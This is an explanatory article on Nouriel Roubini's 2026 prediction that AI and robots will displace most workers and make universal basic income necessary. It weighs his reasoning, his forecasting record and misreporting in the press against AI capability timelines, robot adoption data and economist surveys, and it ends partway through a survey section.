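# Nouriel Roubini's prediction that AI will make universal basic income necessary within 25 years

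## What did Roubini predict in July 2026?

On July 17, 2026, the economist Nouriel Roubini said on Bloomberg Television that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will replace a large part of the population at work within 20 to 25 years, and that everyone will eventually need some form of universal basic income. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no income test or work requirement. If the UBI were $1,000 a month, a surgeon and an unemployed cook would each get that amount. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* similarly defines it as cash for all with no strings attached.

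*‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini breaks with the crowd on the AI bubble* (Roytburg and Lichtenberg, 2025) notes that Roubini runs the consultancy Roubini Macro Associates and is a professor emeritus at New York University's Stern School of Business. He earned the nickname "Dr. Doom" with his warnings, above all of the 2008 financial crash, which he was among the first to predict. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, recalled in 2008 that Roubini had "sounded like a madman in 2006" and "was a prophet when he returned" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Correctly predicting a credit crisis two years away is not much evidence about the labor market of 2050, but it helps explain why his answer to a question about pensions made news in several languages.

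### The interview of July 17

The question was how to repair Social Security, the US public pension system, whose trust fund is due to run out by 2032. *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income* (Ma, 2026) reported the exchange the next day. A common proposal is to raise the retirement age, so that people pay in for longer and draw benefits for fewer years. Roubini answered that this will not be enough, because AI and robots will have replaced so many workers. A higher retirement age helps the fund only if people in their late sixties have jobs, since otherwise they would be unemployed instead of retired and would pay no payroll tax.

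He then went beyond pensions. "Eventually," he said, "we need some form of universal basic income for everybody", both "while they work and once they retire". He added, "We're already on the way."

That last remark is puzzling at first, since the United States has no national UBI. In an interview with the same channel early in 2026 (transcript on Dailymotion), Roubini listed programs including Medicaid, food stamps, unemployment benefit and Social Security, and described them collectively as a means-tested UBI. By the usual definitions that is a contradiction, because a UBI goes to everyone, while a means-tested benefit goes only to people below some income and shrinks as they earn more. For example, a benefit of $1,000 a month that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned ends once earnings reach $2,000 a month. Food stamps work roughly like this. Social Security pensions depend on age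 and work record instead, and neither program pays everybody. Roubini seems to mean that the country already taxes high earners to support other people, and that he expects this support to grow until it covers everyone.

Roubini expects economic growth to fund the basic income. He expects AI to develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive work. One such system could prepare a tax return, interpret a scan and plan a building site, but it would need a robot to lay the bricks. He expects annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) to rise from 2–4 percent at the end of this decade to 6 percent by 2040 and 10 percent by 2050.

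Because growth compounds, small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in the size of the economy. At 2 percent a year an economy doubles in about 35 years, at 4 percent in 18, at 6 percent in 12 and at 10 percent in a little over 7. If growth starts at 4 percent in 2030 and rises in a straight line between Roubini's dates, the economy will be about three and a half times as large in 2050 as in 2030, compared with about one and a half times as large at a steady 2 percent.

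At that point, in Roubini's view, the government can tax the "winners" after they have earned their income and pass the money to everyone else. This is ex-post redistribution, and his example is UBI. The alternative he offered is ex-ante redistribution, which spreads ownership or other assets beforehand so that more people receive income directly. For instance, a citizen who holds shares in an AI company receives dividends without the state having to tax somebody else. "Ex-ante means some form of socialism," Roubini said, with the government set to "take over some fraction of the big tech firms". He alluded to a report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. "Socialism" is a strong word for this, since the government would hold only a minority stake and the companies would otherwise stay private. According to Ma, Roubini regards either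 UBI or this kind of socialism as inevitable.

When the interviewer pressed him on the forecast, Roubini called it optimistic rather than gloomy, since it assumes 10 percent growth and "machines doing all the work". He had also been optimistic in earlier interviews. In January he forecast US growth of up to 4 percent by the end of the decade, in Bloomberg Government's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026), and in *Roubini Says He’s Not Concerned About an AI Bubble* he denied that AI investment is a bubble. But "all the work" is hard to reconcile with his other remarks in July. He referred to a large part of the population rather than all of it, and an income for people "while they work" presupposes that some of them still do.

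Ma compares the forecast to one by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who thinks work will become optional in less than 20 years, much as growing vegetables is optional for anyone who can buy them. An important difference is that Roubini describes people whose employers no longer need them, so they have a choice only if they get an income from somewhere else.

### The November statement: 80 percent unemployment

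Ma's account of the July interview contains no figure for how many people would lose their work, but Roubini gave one in November. According to 东方财富网's *AI未来将美国失业率推升至80%？* (2026), a November 18 report by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, Roubini said that if the United States gets a productivity boom from AI, unemployment could reach 80 percent by 2050 and create strong demand for a UBI. Growth would rise from 2 to 10 percent by then. Companies that deploy AI and people in the technology industry would make large gains, while low-skilled workers would risk losing their jobs.

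*'Dr. Doom' Roubini Turns Bearish on AI* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, traces the statement to a Bloomberg interview that week. It quotes him as saying, "Unless we all become superintelligent, an 80% unemployment rate is possible". The quotation may have been translated into Chinese and back into English, so the figure is more trustworthy than the wording. In both accounts, Roubini called 80 percent unemployment possible if the boom comes.

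The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. In the United States, it was 4.1 percent in October 2026. People who have given up looking do not count as unemployed. They instead lower the labor force participation rate, which is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

In a town of 100 adults where 57 have jobs, 3 are looking and 40 are doing neither, participation is 60 percent and unemployment is 5 percent. Suppose machines replace 45 of the 57 workers. If all 45 keep looking for work, 48 of the 60 people in the labor force have no job, and unemployment is 80 percent, Roubini's figure. If all 45 give up, the labor force shrinks to 15 people, of whom 3 are looking, so unemployment is 20 percent and participation is 15 percent. In both cases 12 people have work. A world much like the one Roubini describes could therefore arrive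 with an official unemployment rate far below 80 percent, especially if a basic income made it easier to stop looking. His forecast makes more sense as a claim about how few people will have paid work than as a claim about the unemployment rate.

Early in 2026, Roubini described the joblessness he has in mind as "permanent technological unemployment". Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. For example, if self-driving trucks displace 1,000 drivers in a region and only 300 find other work, the other 700 are technologically unemployed. "Permanent" makes the claim much stronger because it rules out new work catching up later.

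In the same interview he worried about a fall in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. If a bakery earns $100 after paying for flour and power, and pays $60 of that in wages, its labor share is 60 percent. If the owner buys a machine and total wages drop to $20, the share is 20 percent, even if the bakery sells as much bread as before. The labor share can fall alongside a rise in unemployment, but it can also fall while everyone keeps a job, if wages grow more slowly than profits.

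In July, Roubini's example of ex-ante redistribution was a government stake in technology companies. In November, his examples were universal inheritance (a sum of capital for everyone) and universal health care. He again said that redistribution had already begun, citing evidence that included large donations by business leaders to "Trump Accounts" (investment accounts that the federal government set up for children) and growing talk of a wealth tax. That evidence is mixed at best, because California had just rejected a 5 percent wealth tax on billionaires.

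### Where the press strayed

Several outlets made the prediction firmer, larger or newer than it was. The best-known version is the headline of IBTimes UK's *'Dr. Doom' Predicts AI Will Force Universal Basic Income Within 25 Years* (2026). Roubini gave 20 to 25 years for the replacement of workers, but for UBI he said "eventually". The headline writer's inference has some basis, since Roubini places the 10 percent growth that would pay for redistribution around 2050. But he could be right about the jobs in 2050 even if the payments came a decade later or in another form.

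The same article's subheading misstates the forecast as AI "boosting global output to 10% by 2050". Roubini's 10 percent was the annual growth rate of output. A reader who takes the subheading to mean a single gain of 10 percent by 2050 will picture extra growth of about 0.4 percent a year, a small fraction of what he forecast. The OECD's *Economist Nouriel Roubini Predicts AI-Induced Job Losses Will Necessitate Universal Basic Income* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, understates the forecast as "potentially doubling economic growth", when a rise from 2 to 10 percent multiplies the growth rate by five.

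It is also unclear which economy these growth figures describe. *Ρουμπινί* (Νιάκα, 2026), published on the Greek site Sofokleousin, applied the 6 and 10 percent to world GDP, while Ma names no country. The figures more likely refer to the United States, because Roubini's earlier forecast of 4 percent did, as did the rise from 2 to 10 percent in the November reports.

*Βόμβα από Roubini* (2026), published by bankingnews.gr, distorted the November figure more. Its headline told Greek readers that 80 percent of them will be unemployed by 2050 and that wages are finished. Roubini had called the figure "possible" and was talking about the United States, and an unemployment rate counts only people in the labor force. But early in 2026 he had been nearly as definite as the headline, saying that once growth is 10 percent, "unemployment is going to be 80%".

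That earlier remark also contradicts BigGo Finance's claim that he had turned bearish in November. Months before, he had paired 10 percent growth with 80 percent unemployment and called it a better world than the alternatives because there would be so much to redistribute. His optimism in July and his alarm in November are part of the same forecast, and the tone depends on whether one looks first at the growth or at the jobs. An undated Asia Times article attributes a narrower version of the 80 percent figure to him, with job losses of up to that level "in many sectors".

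### The links of the chain

The forecast joins several claims that could come apart. Growth might soar while most people keep their jobs, or machines might displace millions of workers without producing anything like 10 percent growth, which would leave far less to share out. For Roubini to be right as a whole, all of the following have to hold:

1. AI and robots become able to do most jobs, physical as well as cognitive, within 20 to 25 years.
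2. Employers then use machines in place of people, and new kinds of work do not absorb those who lose their jobs.
3. Economic growth climbs to about 10 percent a year by 2050.
4. Governments respond to mass job loss by taxing the winners or taking shares in AI companies.
5. The result is a UBI that the state can afford, or a form of shared ownership that does the same job.

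## What is his argument, and how has it changed?

Roubini has warned since at least 2014 that machines may permanently replace some workers, and that the state may then have to support those workers. His view of the rest of the economy has changed far more. In 2022 he predicted stagnation and a debt crisis, but by 2026 he predicted a boom large enough to support everyone.

### Technology that saves labor

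Roubini (2014) made an early version of the argument in *Where Will All the Workers Go?*, a column published on the last day of 2014. He described new technology as having three biases. It is capital-intensive, which favors people who already have money to invest; skill-intensive, which favors people with technical training; and labor-saving, which reduces the number of unskilled and semi-skilled jobs. He wrote that the factory of the future might have 1,000 robots and one worker. Most of the income from such a factory would go to whoever owns the robots and some to the remaining worker, while the assembly workers the robots replaced would get nothing.

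The full essay, which Social Europe also ran as *Will Technology Destroy Jobs?*, explains why he doubted that services would keep absorbing those workers. A patient in New York could have a scan read in Bangalore for a quarter of the local price, he argued, and sooner or later software would read it better and more cheaply than the radiologist there. He thought online courses might displace teachers in the same way, and that driverless cars might make millions of jobs obsolete "in a matter of years".

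He also thought the losses would spread beyond the people who lost their jobs. Poorer households spend most of any extra income, while rich households and companies save more of it. If $100 moves from a family that would spend $95 of it to one that would spend $50, shops sell $45 less. Roubini still uses this underconsumption argument, now as a reason to expect governments to redistribute.

In 2014, Roubini put education first among his remedies, and recalled how governments had curbed the worst effects of industrialization by banning child labor and building a safety net. He thought "permanent income support" would become necessary only if education fell short, and only for people whose jobs had gone to software and machines, which is narrower than a UBI. He also called it "uncertain" whether demand for labor would keep growing.

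### When machines replace brainpower

Roubini had dropped most of his hedging by October 2022, when he published the book *MegaThreats*. In *The AI Threat*, an essay adapted from the book, he begins by granting that technology has not so far destroyed jobs overall. He then has to explain why AI should be different.

Roubini argues that earlier machines mostly replaced physical labor. Farm workers moved into factories, and when factories shed workers, the service sector hired. The good new jobs required thinking that machines couldn't do. In his account, AI takes away that option. It took over routine work first, then cognitive work that follows a set sequence of steps, and it is now starting on creative work. A bookkeeper who lost her job to software could once retrain as a financial adviser, but if Roubini is right, software may be advising clients by the time she finishes the course.

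Roubini considers the obvious objection that nobody can foresee what jobs people will do next. He takes it from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who point out that when farm jobs began to vanish, no one predicted careers in electronics or data processing. He answers that new jobs will not help if algorithms can fill those as well. This is the most important step in his argument, and it depends on the very strong premise that machines will be able to do nearly every new job about when it appears, and more cheaply than a person. If they could do only nine tenths of all work, new jobs might still appear in the remaining tenth.

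The evidence in the essay is weaker than the reasoning. Roubini compares Meta with Ford. In late 2021, Meta was worth $942 billion and had roughly 60,000 workers, while Ford was worth $77 billion and had 186,000. That is almost $16 million of market value per worker at Meta and about $400,000 at Ford. So a very valuable company can now operate with few workers. But a laid-off car worker was never likely to end up at Meta, and the figures are little help in judging whether hospitals, restaurants and schools will hire him.

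He also cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that computers could readily replace 47 percent of American jobs, and puts it next to the 25 percent unemployment of the Great Depression. But the 47 percent is the share of jobs that could be automated, while the 25 percent is the share of workers who were unemployed.

A third piece of evidence does measure an effect. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers employment by 0.2 percent and wages by 0.5 percent. That means two jobs lost per robot, which is far from mass unemployment. Roubini also includes failures. Walmart dropped its inventory robots in 2020 because people scanned the shelves more efficiently, and the CaliBurger chain retired its first burger-flipping robot and hired more staff. CaliBurger later installed a newer model, and Roubini treats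 such cases as delays.

Roubini's argument about brainpower does not explain why bricklayers and cleaners would lose their jobs. In the essay, he pointed to 3D printing, citing a house on Long Island whose frame went up in nine days with two workers watching the equipment. Later, in an interview relayed by The Wealth Advisor's *Humanoid robots may upend economy, warns Nouriel 'Dr. Doom' Roubini*, he said that a humanoid robot could follow a construction or factory worker for a few months, learn everything the worker does and then take over. He expected this within "literally [a] year or two", much sooner than anything in his 2026 forecast.

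The essay sets no date for the end of most work, and Roubini wrote that no one knows how long it will take. His present estimate of 20 to 25 years may come from a conversation he reports with Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, who thought the singularity was about twenty years and five major innovations away. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological growth runs out of control. Twenty years from 2022 is 2042, a little earlier than the date Roubini now gives for AGI.

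### The remedy he called impossible

Roubini wrote in the same essay that "it's time to tax the winners." He saw little difference between taxing robots and taxing the people who own them. The money could pay for a UBI or better public services. Alternatively, the state could give everyone a share in all firms, which he described as a form of socialism. When he presented a choice between a basic income and "some form of socialism" in July 2026, he had already described both options almost four years earlier.

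Roubini was much less sure in 2022 that any of this would happen. In a November interview, *Fortune speaks to Nouriel Roubini* (Daniel, 2022), he said that AI could leave people permanently unemployed through no fault of their own, and that the way to avoid a revolution was to tax the winners and pay the losers a basic income. But he said of introducing a UBI then, "Today, it's impossible", because even $1,000 a month would cost a fifth of GDP.

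He also objected that people do not want to live on welfare for the rest of their lives, because they come to feel like "parasites" and want the dignity of work. He was not sure that a UBI was politically feasible, either for the people left behind or for the winners. He pictured the jobless playing video games, taking drugs and dying, and said this was already happening.

By 2026 Roubini thought that UBI, which he had earlier considered impossible, was on its way. Faster growth explains part of the change, since a fixed payment takes a smaller share of a larger economy. He also changed what he counts as a UBI. In 2022 he meant a check for every American, but in an interview in early 2026 he counted existing benefits, funded by taxes such as the 54 percent marginal rate he pays in New York City. By the 2022 definition, the country has hardly moved toward a UBI. In the interview he also left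 out his earlier objection about the dignity of work, although he granted that permanent unemployment would be "socially disruptive". Growth does not answer that objection, which would apply to far more people if 80 percent of the workforce had no job.

### From Dr. Doom to "Dr. Boom"

Roubini turned optimistic between November 2023 and August 2024, judging by the headlines in Fortune's *Nouriel Roubini*, a running list of the magazine's articles about him. In November he warned that a market "bloodbath" would probably continue, and by the following August he was "actually upbeat about the economy". In April 2025 he told a conference in Greece that US growth could reach 4 percent by the end of the decade, and mentioned 6 percent for the end of the next. By December The Irish Times had published a profile about the change, *How Dr Gloom became Dr Boom* (2025).

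His slogan for the new view is "tech trumps tariffs". *Reaffirms American exceptionalism will continue*, a page on his website, illustrates it with an example in which new technology adds 2 percentage points to annual growth, while tariffs and other bad policies subtract half a point. The gain is four times the loss, the same ratio he gave Bloomberg Government in January 2026. Taken literally, those numbers raise growth from 2 percent to 3.5 percent, slightly below his figure of 4 percent.

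Roubini stopped predicting a debt crisis for the same reason. Economists judge a country's debt against its GDP, so the burden shrinks if the economy grows faster than the debt. In a November 2025 essay, reported by Roytburg and Lichtenberg, he argued that official projections show US debt soaring because they assume real growth of 1.6 percent a year. By his account, the ratio of debt to GDP levels off if growth averages 2.3 percent, and falls if it averages 3 percent or more. In *The AI Threat* he had argued that a larger economy would not help the workers left behind, whose debts would only get worse. That is almost the reverse of his later view, but both can be true because one claim is about government debt and the other about household debt.

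He explained the change in the interview of early 2026, which Bloomberg Television most likely broadcast on February 18. According to the transcript on Dailymotion, he said that *MegaThreats* had described both a good and a bad outcome. The good one was speculative in October 2022, he said, because ChatGPT was not yet out, no laboratory had shown that fusion could yield net energy, and quantum computers had yet to improve. "All those things happened," he said, so he now expects the "utopian equilibrium".

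Some evidence supports this account. *Is your organization prepared?*, a review of the book, reports its claim that growth of 5 to 6 percent could pay down debts and help deal with technological unemployment. In *Nouriel Roubini predicts a bright future*, a column written after the book came out, Roubini offered hope to a world that could first survive a few decades of instability. So he did not make up the hopeful scenario afterwards. But few readers of *The AI Threat* would have guessed that he thought it possible, because he wrote there that he foresaw no happy future in which new jobs replace the old ones, and that "this revolution looks terminal".

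His explanation also covers only half of the change. Better AI is a reason to expect faster growth, but by his own argument it is equally a reason to expect faster job loss. His utopia depends on governments sharing out the gains, which he doubted in 2022 and now takes almost for granted. Yet both his reasons for expecting them to do so, the threat of revolution and the shortage of spending, were already in his 2022 work. Larger gains would make sharing easier for the winners to afford, but advances in AI since 2022 don't show that the winners will agree to it.

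### The inverted J-curve

The interviewer in February asked what had happened to the job losses. Roubini replied that they were still coming, along "a bit of an inverted kind of a J-curve". A J-curve dips before climbing above its starting point. In Roubini's inverted version, demand for labor first rises and later falls far below where it began.

He expects employment to rise at first because people have to build the data centers and because he foresees an investment boom across the economy. For a few years, he said, "we're going to be actually okay", though he conceded that first jobs for graduates were already scarce. He expects employment to fall when AGI arrives, which he dated to between 2046 and 2050, along with growth of 10 percent and unemployment of 80 percent. An electrician, for example, might be busier than ever wiring a data center in 2028, then lose the trade in the 2040s to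 robots that run on the data center's computers.

In November, BigGo Finance contrasted the 80 percent figure, by then nine months old, with Roubini's forecast that productivity growth would rise from 1.9 percent to 3 percent by 2030. Both fit the inverted J-curve, because the productivity forecast describes the early, rising stretch and the 80 percent figure describes the end.

Roubini mistakenly said that the economy doubles every five years at 10 percent growth. Doubling takes a little over seven years at that rate, and doubling in five would require growth of about 15 percent.

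The curve also makes the forecast hard to test for now. BigGo Finance notes that professional and business services added 70,000 jobs in October 2026, against a monthly average of 15,000, and describes the labor market as far from Roubini's scenario. He could answer that these gains fit his forecast, since his curve is supposed to go up first. Healthy employment in the late 2020s is therefore little evidence either way, because people who expect no mass unemployment also predict it. The first of his numerical predictions that could clearly prove wrong is growth of about 4 percent by 2030.

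### His record as a forecaster

Roubini's reputation rests on one very good forecast. Lider's *Roubini (Dr. Doom): Threats Are Piling Up, and We Are Doing Nothing* (2022) recalls that in August 2006 he put the probability of a US recession at 70 percent. Wall Street dismissed the warning. The recession began in December 2007, and the banking crisis peaked the following autumn. He had based his forecast on the housing market and made it early enough that he would have been embarrassed if he was wrong.

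His 2022 forecasts proved inaccurate. He told Daniel that the recession would not be short and shallow, and that a "Great Stagflationary Debt Crisis" was coming, much worse than the 1970s and probably as bad as 2008. (Stagflation is high inflation together with weak growth.) He expected stocks to fall at least another 10 percent, and another 30 percent if the crisis matched 2008. He said he could not rule out a variant of the Great Depression. In December he was still warning of a "deep and protracted" recession, according to Daniel (2022), in *‘Slow-motion train wreck’*.

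None of this happened in the United States. Output grew by 2.5 to 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024, unemployment stayed below 4.5 percent and inflation fell to about 3 percent. Some regional banks failed in the spring of 2023, but no general debt crisis followed. The S&P 500 index had reached its low in October 2022, the month before the interview appeared, and was up by about half by the end of 2024, so a retiree who sold shares on his advice would have missed the gain.

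In February 2026, however, Roubini said that *MegaThreats* had predicted lower growth and higher inflation, "and that's exactly what happened". *Warned of Megathreats and a secular boom*, on his website, also says the book's predictions "clearly" came true. Inflation had been very high, but it peaked in June 2022, four months before the book came out.

In November 2025, Roubini's baseline forecast in *The Outlook for the U.S. Economy in 2026* (Roubini, 2025) was a few months of "growth recession", meaning growth below its usual trend. Three months later, with growth in the latest two quarters at 4.3 percent and an estimated 3.7 percent, he said that the growth recession "everybody" had predicted had not arrived.

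One correct forecast and one large miss are too few to measure anyone's skill. Anyone who keeps predicting a recession will also be right eventually, since the United States has had one about every six years since 1945. Roubini's 2006 warning stands out because he named the cause.

Roubini's mistaken 2022 forecast relied on history. He said that in 60 years the Federal Reserve had never avoided a hard landing when it raised interest rates with inflation above 5 percent and unemployment below 5 percent. Such episodes are rare, so the rule rested on a handful of cases, and it failed the next time. On AI, he instead sets aside two centuries in which new work always turned up. Either approach can be correct, but he was about equally confident both times, so his confidence is a poor guide to whether he is right. He gave a probability in 2006, but on AI he has wavered between treating 80 percent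 unemployment as certain and as possible.

Roubini's 2008 and 2022 forecasts were about credit and interest rates, and events settled them within a couple of years, so they are little like his forecast for 2050. Nobody has a record of 25-year forecasts about AI, and the closest he has is a 2014 column. Twelve years later, driverless cars carry passengers and software reads scans. But people still drive most of the world's taxis and trucks, and US unemployment has fallen from 5.6 percent in the month he wrote to 4.1 percent now. He was right about the technology's direction but too early about its effect on jobs, and an error of that size could easily move his 2050 date to the 2060s or later.

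## Could AI and robots do most jobs within 25 years?

Roubini's forecast depends on three separate dates: when AI can do most cognitive work, when robots can do most physical work, and when employers have adopted both. In a hospital pharmacy, for example, software might be able to check every prescription by 2028 and a robot might be able to fill them by 2038, but the staff would keep their jobs until the hospital had bought both systems and regulators had approved them. Roubini's 20 to 25 years has to include adoption, because he says machines will have replaced people by then.

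### When could AI do most cognitive work?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. A task's length is the time people need to do it, which METR measures first. If a model can fix a bug that takes a programmer two hours but usually fails at longer jobs, its "time horizon" is about two hours. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would be finishing year-long tasks by the summer of 2028.

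The case for very early dates also relies on AI speeding up its own development. METR's researchers examined this at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

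Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so capable that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If that happens, the part of Roubini's forecast about cognitive work will come true about 20 years early.

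The group mostly extrapolates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and doing the same with self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up staff gives mid-2028. The group's own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of the present speed, gives February 2027.

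The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the calculations draw on data from the same company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The forecasters' model had also just missed badly when, in August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed of AI progress that METR's report implied for November. AI may be moving faster than anyone expected, or the model may be poor. The group's dates have already moved a lot this year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's estimate of when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

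There is also evidence that AI can complete long tasks without being able to do whole jobs. Developers train models on code and mathematics by having a computer check the answers, which is harder to do when success is vague or takes years to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in METR's update. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

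Reliability also matters. METR's best-known figures give the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which may be reliable enough for writing a first draft but not for running a payroll. Even a model that succeeds four times out of five will complete five such tasks in a row only about a third of the time, so somebody has to check its work. Nobody knows how long the tasks a model can finish must be before it can replace a worker. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

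A larger panel expects AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had a median of 2047. Together, the experts' 80 percent chance and 2050 median imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

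The panel's definition covers only non-physical work. The AI has to outperform a very good professional (better than 90 percent of colleagues) on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as a person and still meet the definition. At that limit, a system would cost $400,000 to do the work of an accountant who earns $80,000, so the accountant would be unlikely to lose the job to it unless the price fell.

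Roubini expects AGI between 2046 and 2050, which is close to this panel's forecast for cognitive work and much later than the AI Futures Project's. The panel answered before most of the evidence from late 2026 came out. AI that can do most cognitive work by 2050 now looks more likely than not, and this is probably the safest part of his forecast.

### When could robots do most physical work?

Even if AI could do every office job, it still could not do most jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put about 20 percent of the American labor force in business and analytical jobs at the start of 2025, 13 percent in skilled trades and industry, and 46 percent in care and services. Some service jobs, such as answering customers' calls, are also desk work. But unemployment could not reach 80 percent unless machines could also cook, clean, lift patients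 and fix pipes.

Robots are spreading steadily. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, including 354,000 in China, followed by the United States with almost 38,500. Outside manufacturing, IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24 percent. Nearly half move goods around warehouses and similar places.

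These numbers are small next to the number of workers. The world average is 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has the most, at 1,066, which still leaves more than nine employees for every robot. If the world's stock keeps growing by 9 percent a year, it will reach about 43 million in 2050, when there will be well over 3 billion workers. To reach 3.5 billion robots by then, about one per worker, the stock would have to grow by 30 percent a year for 25 years. One robot per worker is a crude yardstick, since a robot can work nights and a good one might replace several people. But the industry expects far slower growth. IFR forecasts that annual installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year.

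Most industrial robots are also unsuited to the varied work that Roubini's prediction covers. They repeat a set movement in a space arranged for them, whereas a plumber works under a different sink every day. Humanoid robots are supposed to handle that variety. In January, Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* described them as moving beyond prototypes, but under pressure to prove their efficiency in real workplaces. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reported that by September, Boston Dynamics had shelved a stock market listing and Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of listings by humanoid makers. Humanoids are still a long way from the robot builder that Roubini once expected within a year or two, although the trouble with listings does not prove that the machines fail.

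Elon Musk's forecast that work will become optional in less than 20 years therefore needs a sharp break in the trend. The forecast isn't absurd, since the world already makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, and at that rate it could build a billion robots in 11 years. If superhuman AI researchers did arrive in 2027, they could work on robots too, and better software might make cheap hardware far more useful. Musk has a financial interest in the forecast, since Tesla is developing a humanoid robot.

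Some economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were doubtful because power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build, a problem that better software does not remove. A robot that can do most physical jobs may well exist by 2050, but it is considerably less likely that there will be enough such robots to do most of the work.

### How quickly would employers adopt them?

Machines may take over a job only decades after they become able to do it. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, writes in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* that automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. Rajan argues that a new technology also needs procedures that assure customers of reliable service. This need helps established companies keep their business even when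 they use older methods.

Electricity also took decades to spread through American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but by around 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half of the factories' mechanical power. Owners had laid out their buildings around a central steam engine and its belts, and they gained little from electricity until they rearranged the machines. Computers spread faster, but the productivity boom that economists credit to information technology came only in the late 1990s, more than a decade after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981.

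The law can add delay. A hospital cannot legally let software prescribe drugs until the rules permit it, and someone has to be liable if a robot drops a patient.

AI might spread faster than these precedents suggest. Office computers can already run AI agents over the internet, so employers need no new buildings, and a capable agent could do much of the work of integrating itself into a company's systems. Rajan himself treats software as an exception to the usual inertia. Robots are more like electric motors, because somebody has to make, install and maintain each one. Rajan expects AI to take over cognitive tasks before skilled physical ones. Plumbers and masons would then still have work for a while, though displaced office workers would retrain to compete with them.

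Roubini expects AGI and 80 percent unemployment at about the same time, which leaves employers almost no time to adopt the technology. His date for the job losses would be more plausible if AGI came earlier than he expects, around 2030, because employers would then have two decades to adopt it.

### What do economists expect?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of AI and its effects on the US economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour. They invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished. Only two of the economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. The researchers weighted the economists' answers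 by experience and region to adjust for who had declined.

Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
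- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties might delay the use of AI systems. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

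Respondents then forecast the economy overall, with all their uncertainty about AI included, and again on the assumption that each of the three scenarios comes true. The economists' medians overall and in the rapid scenario were:

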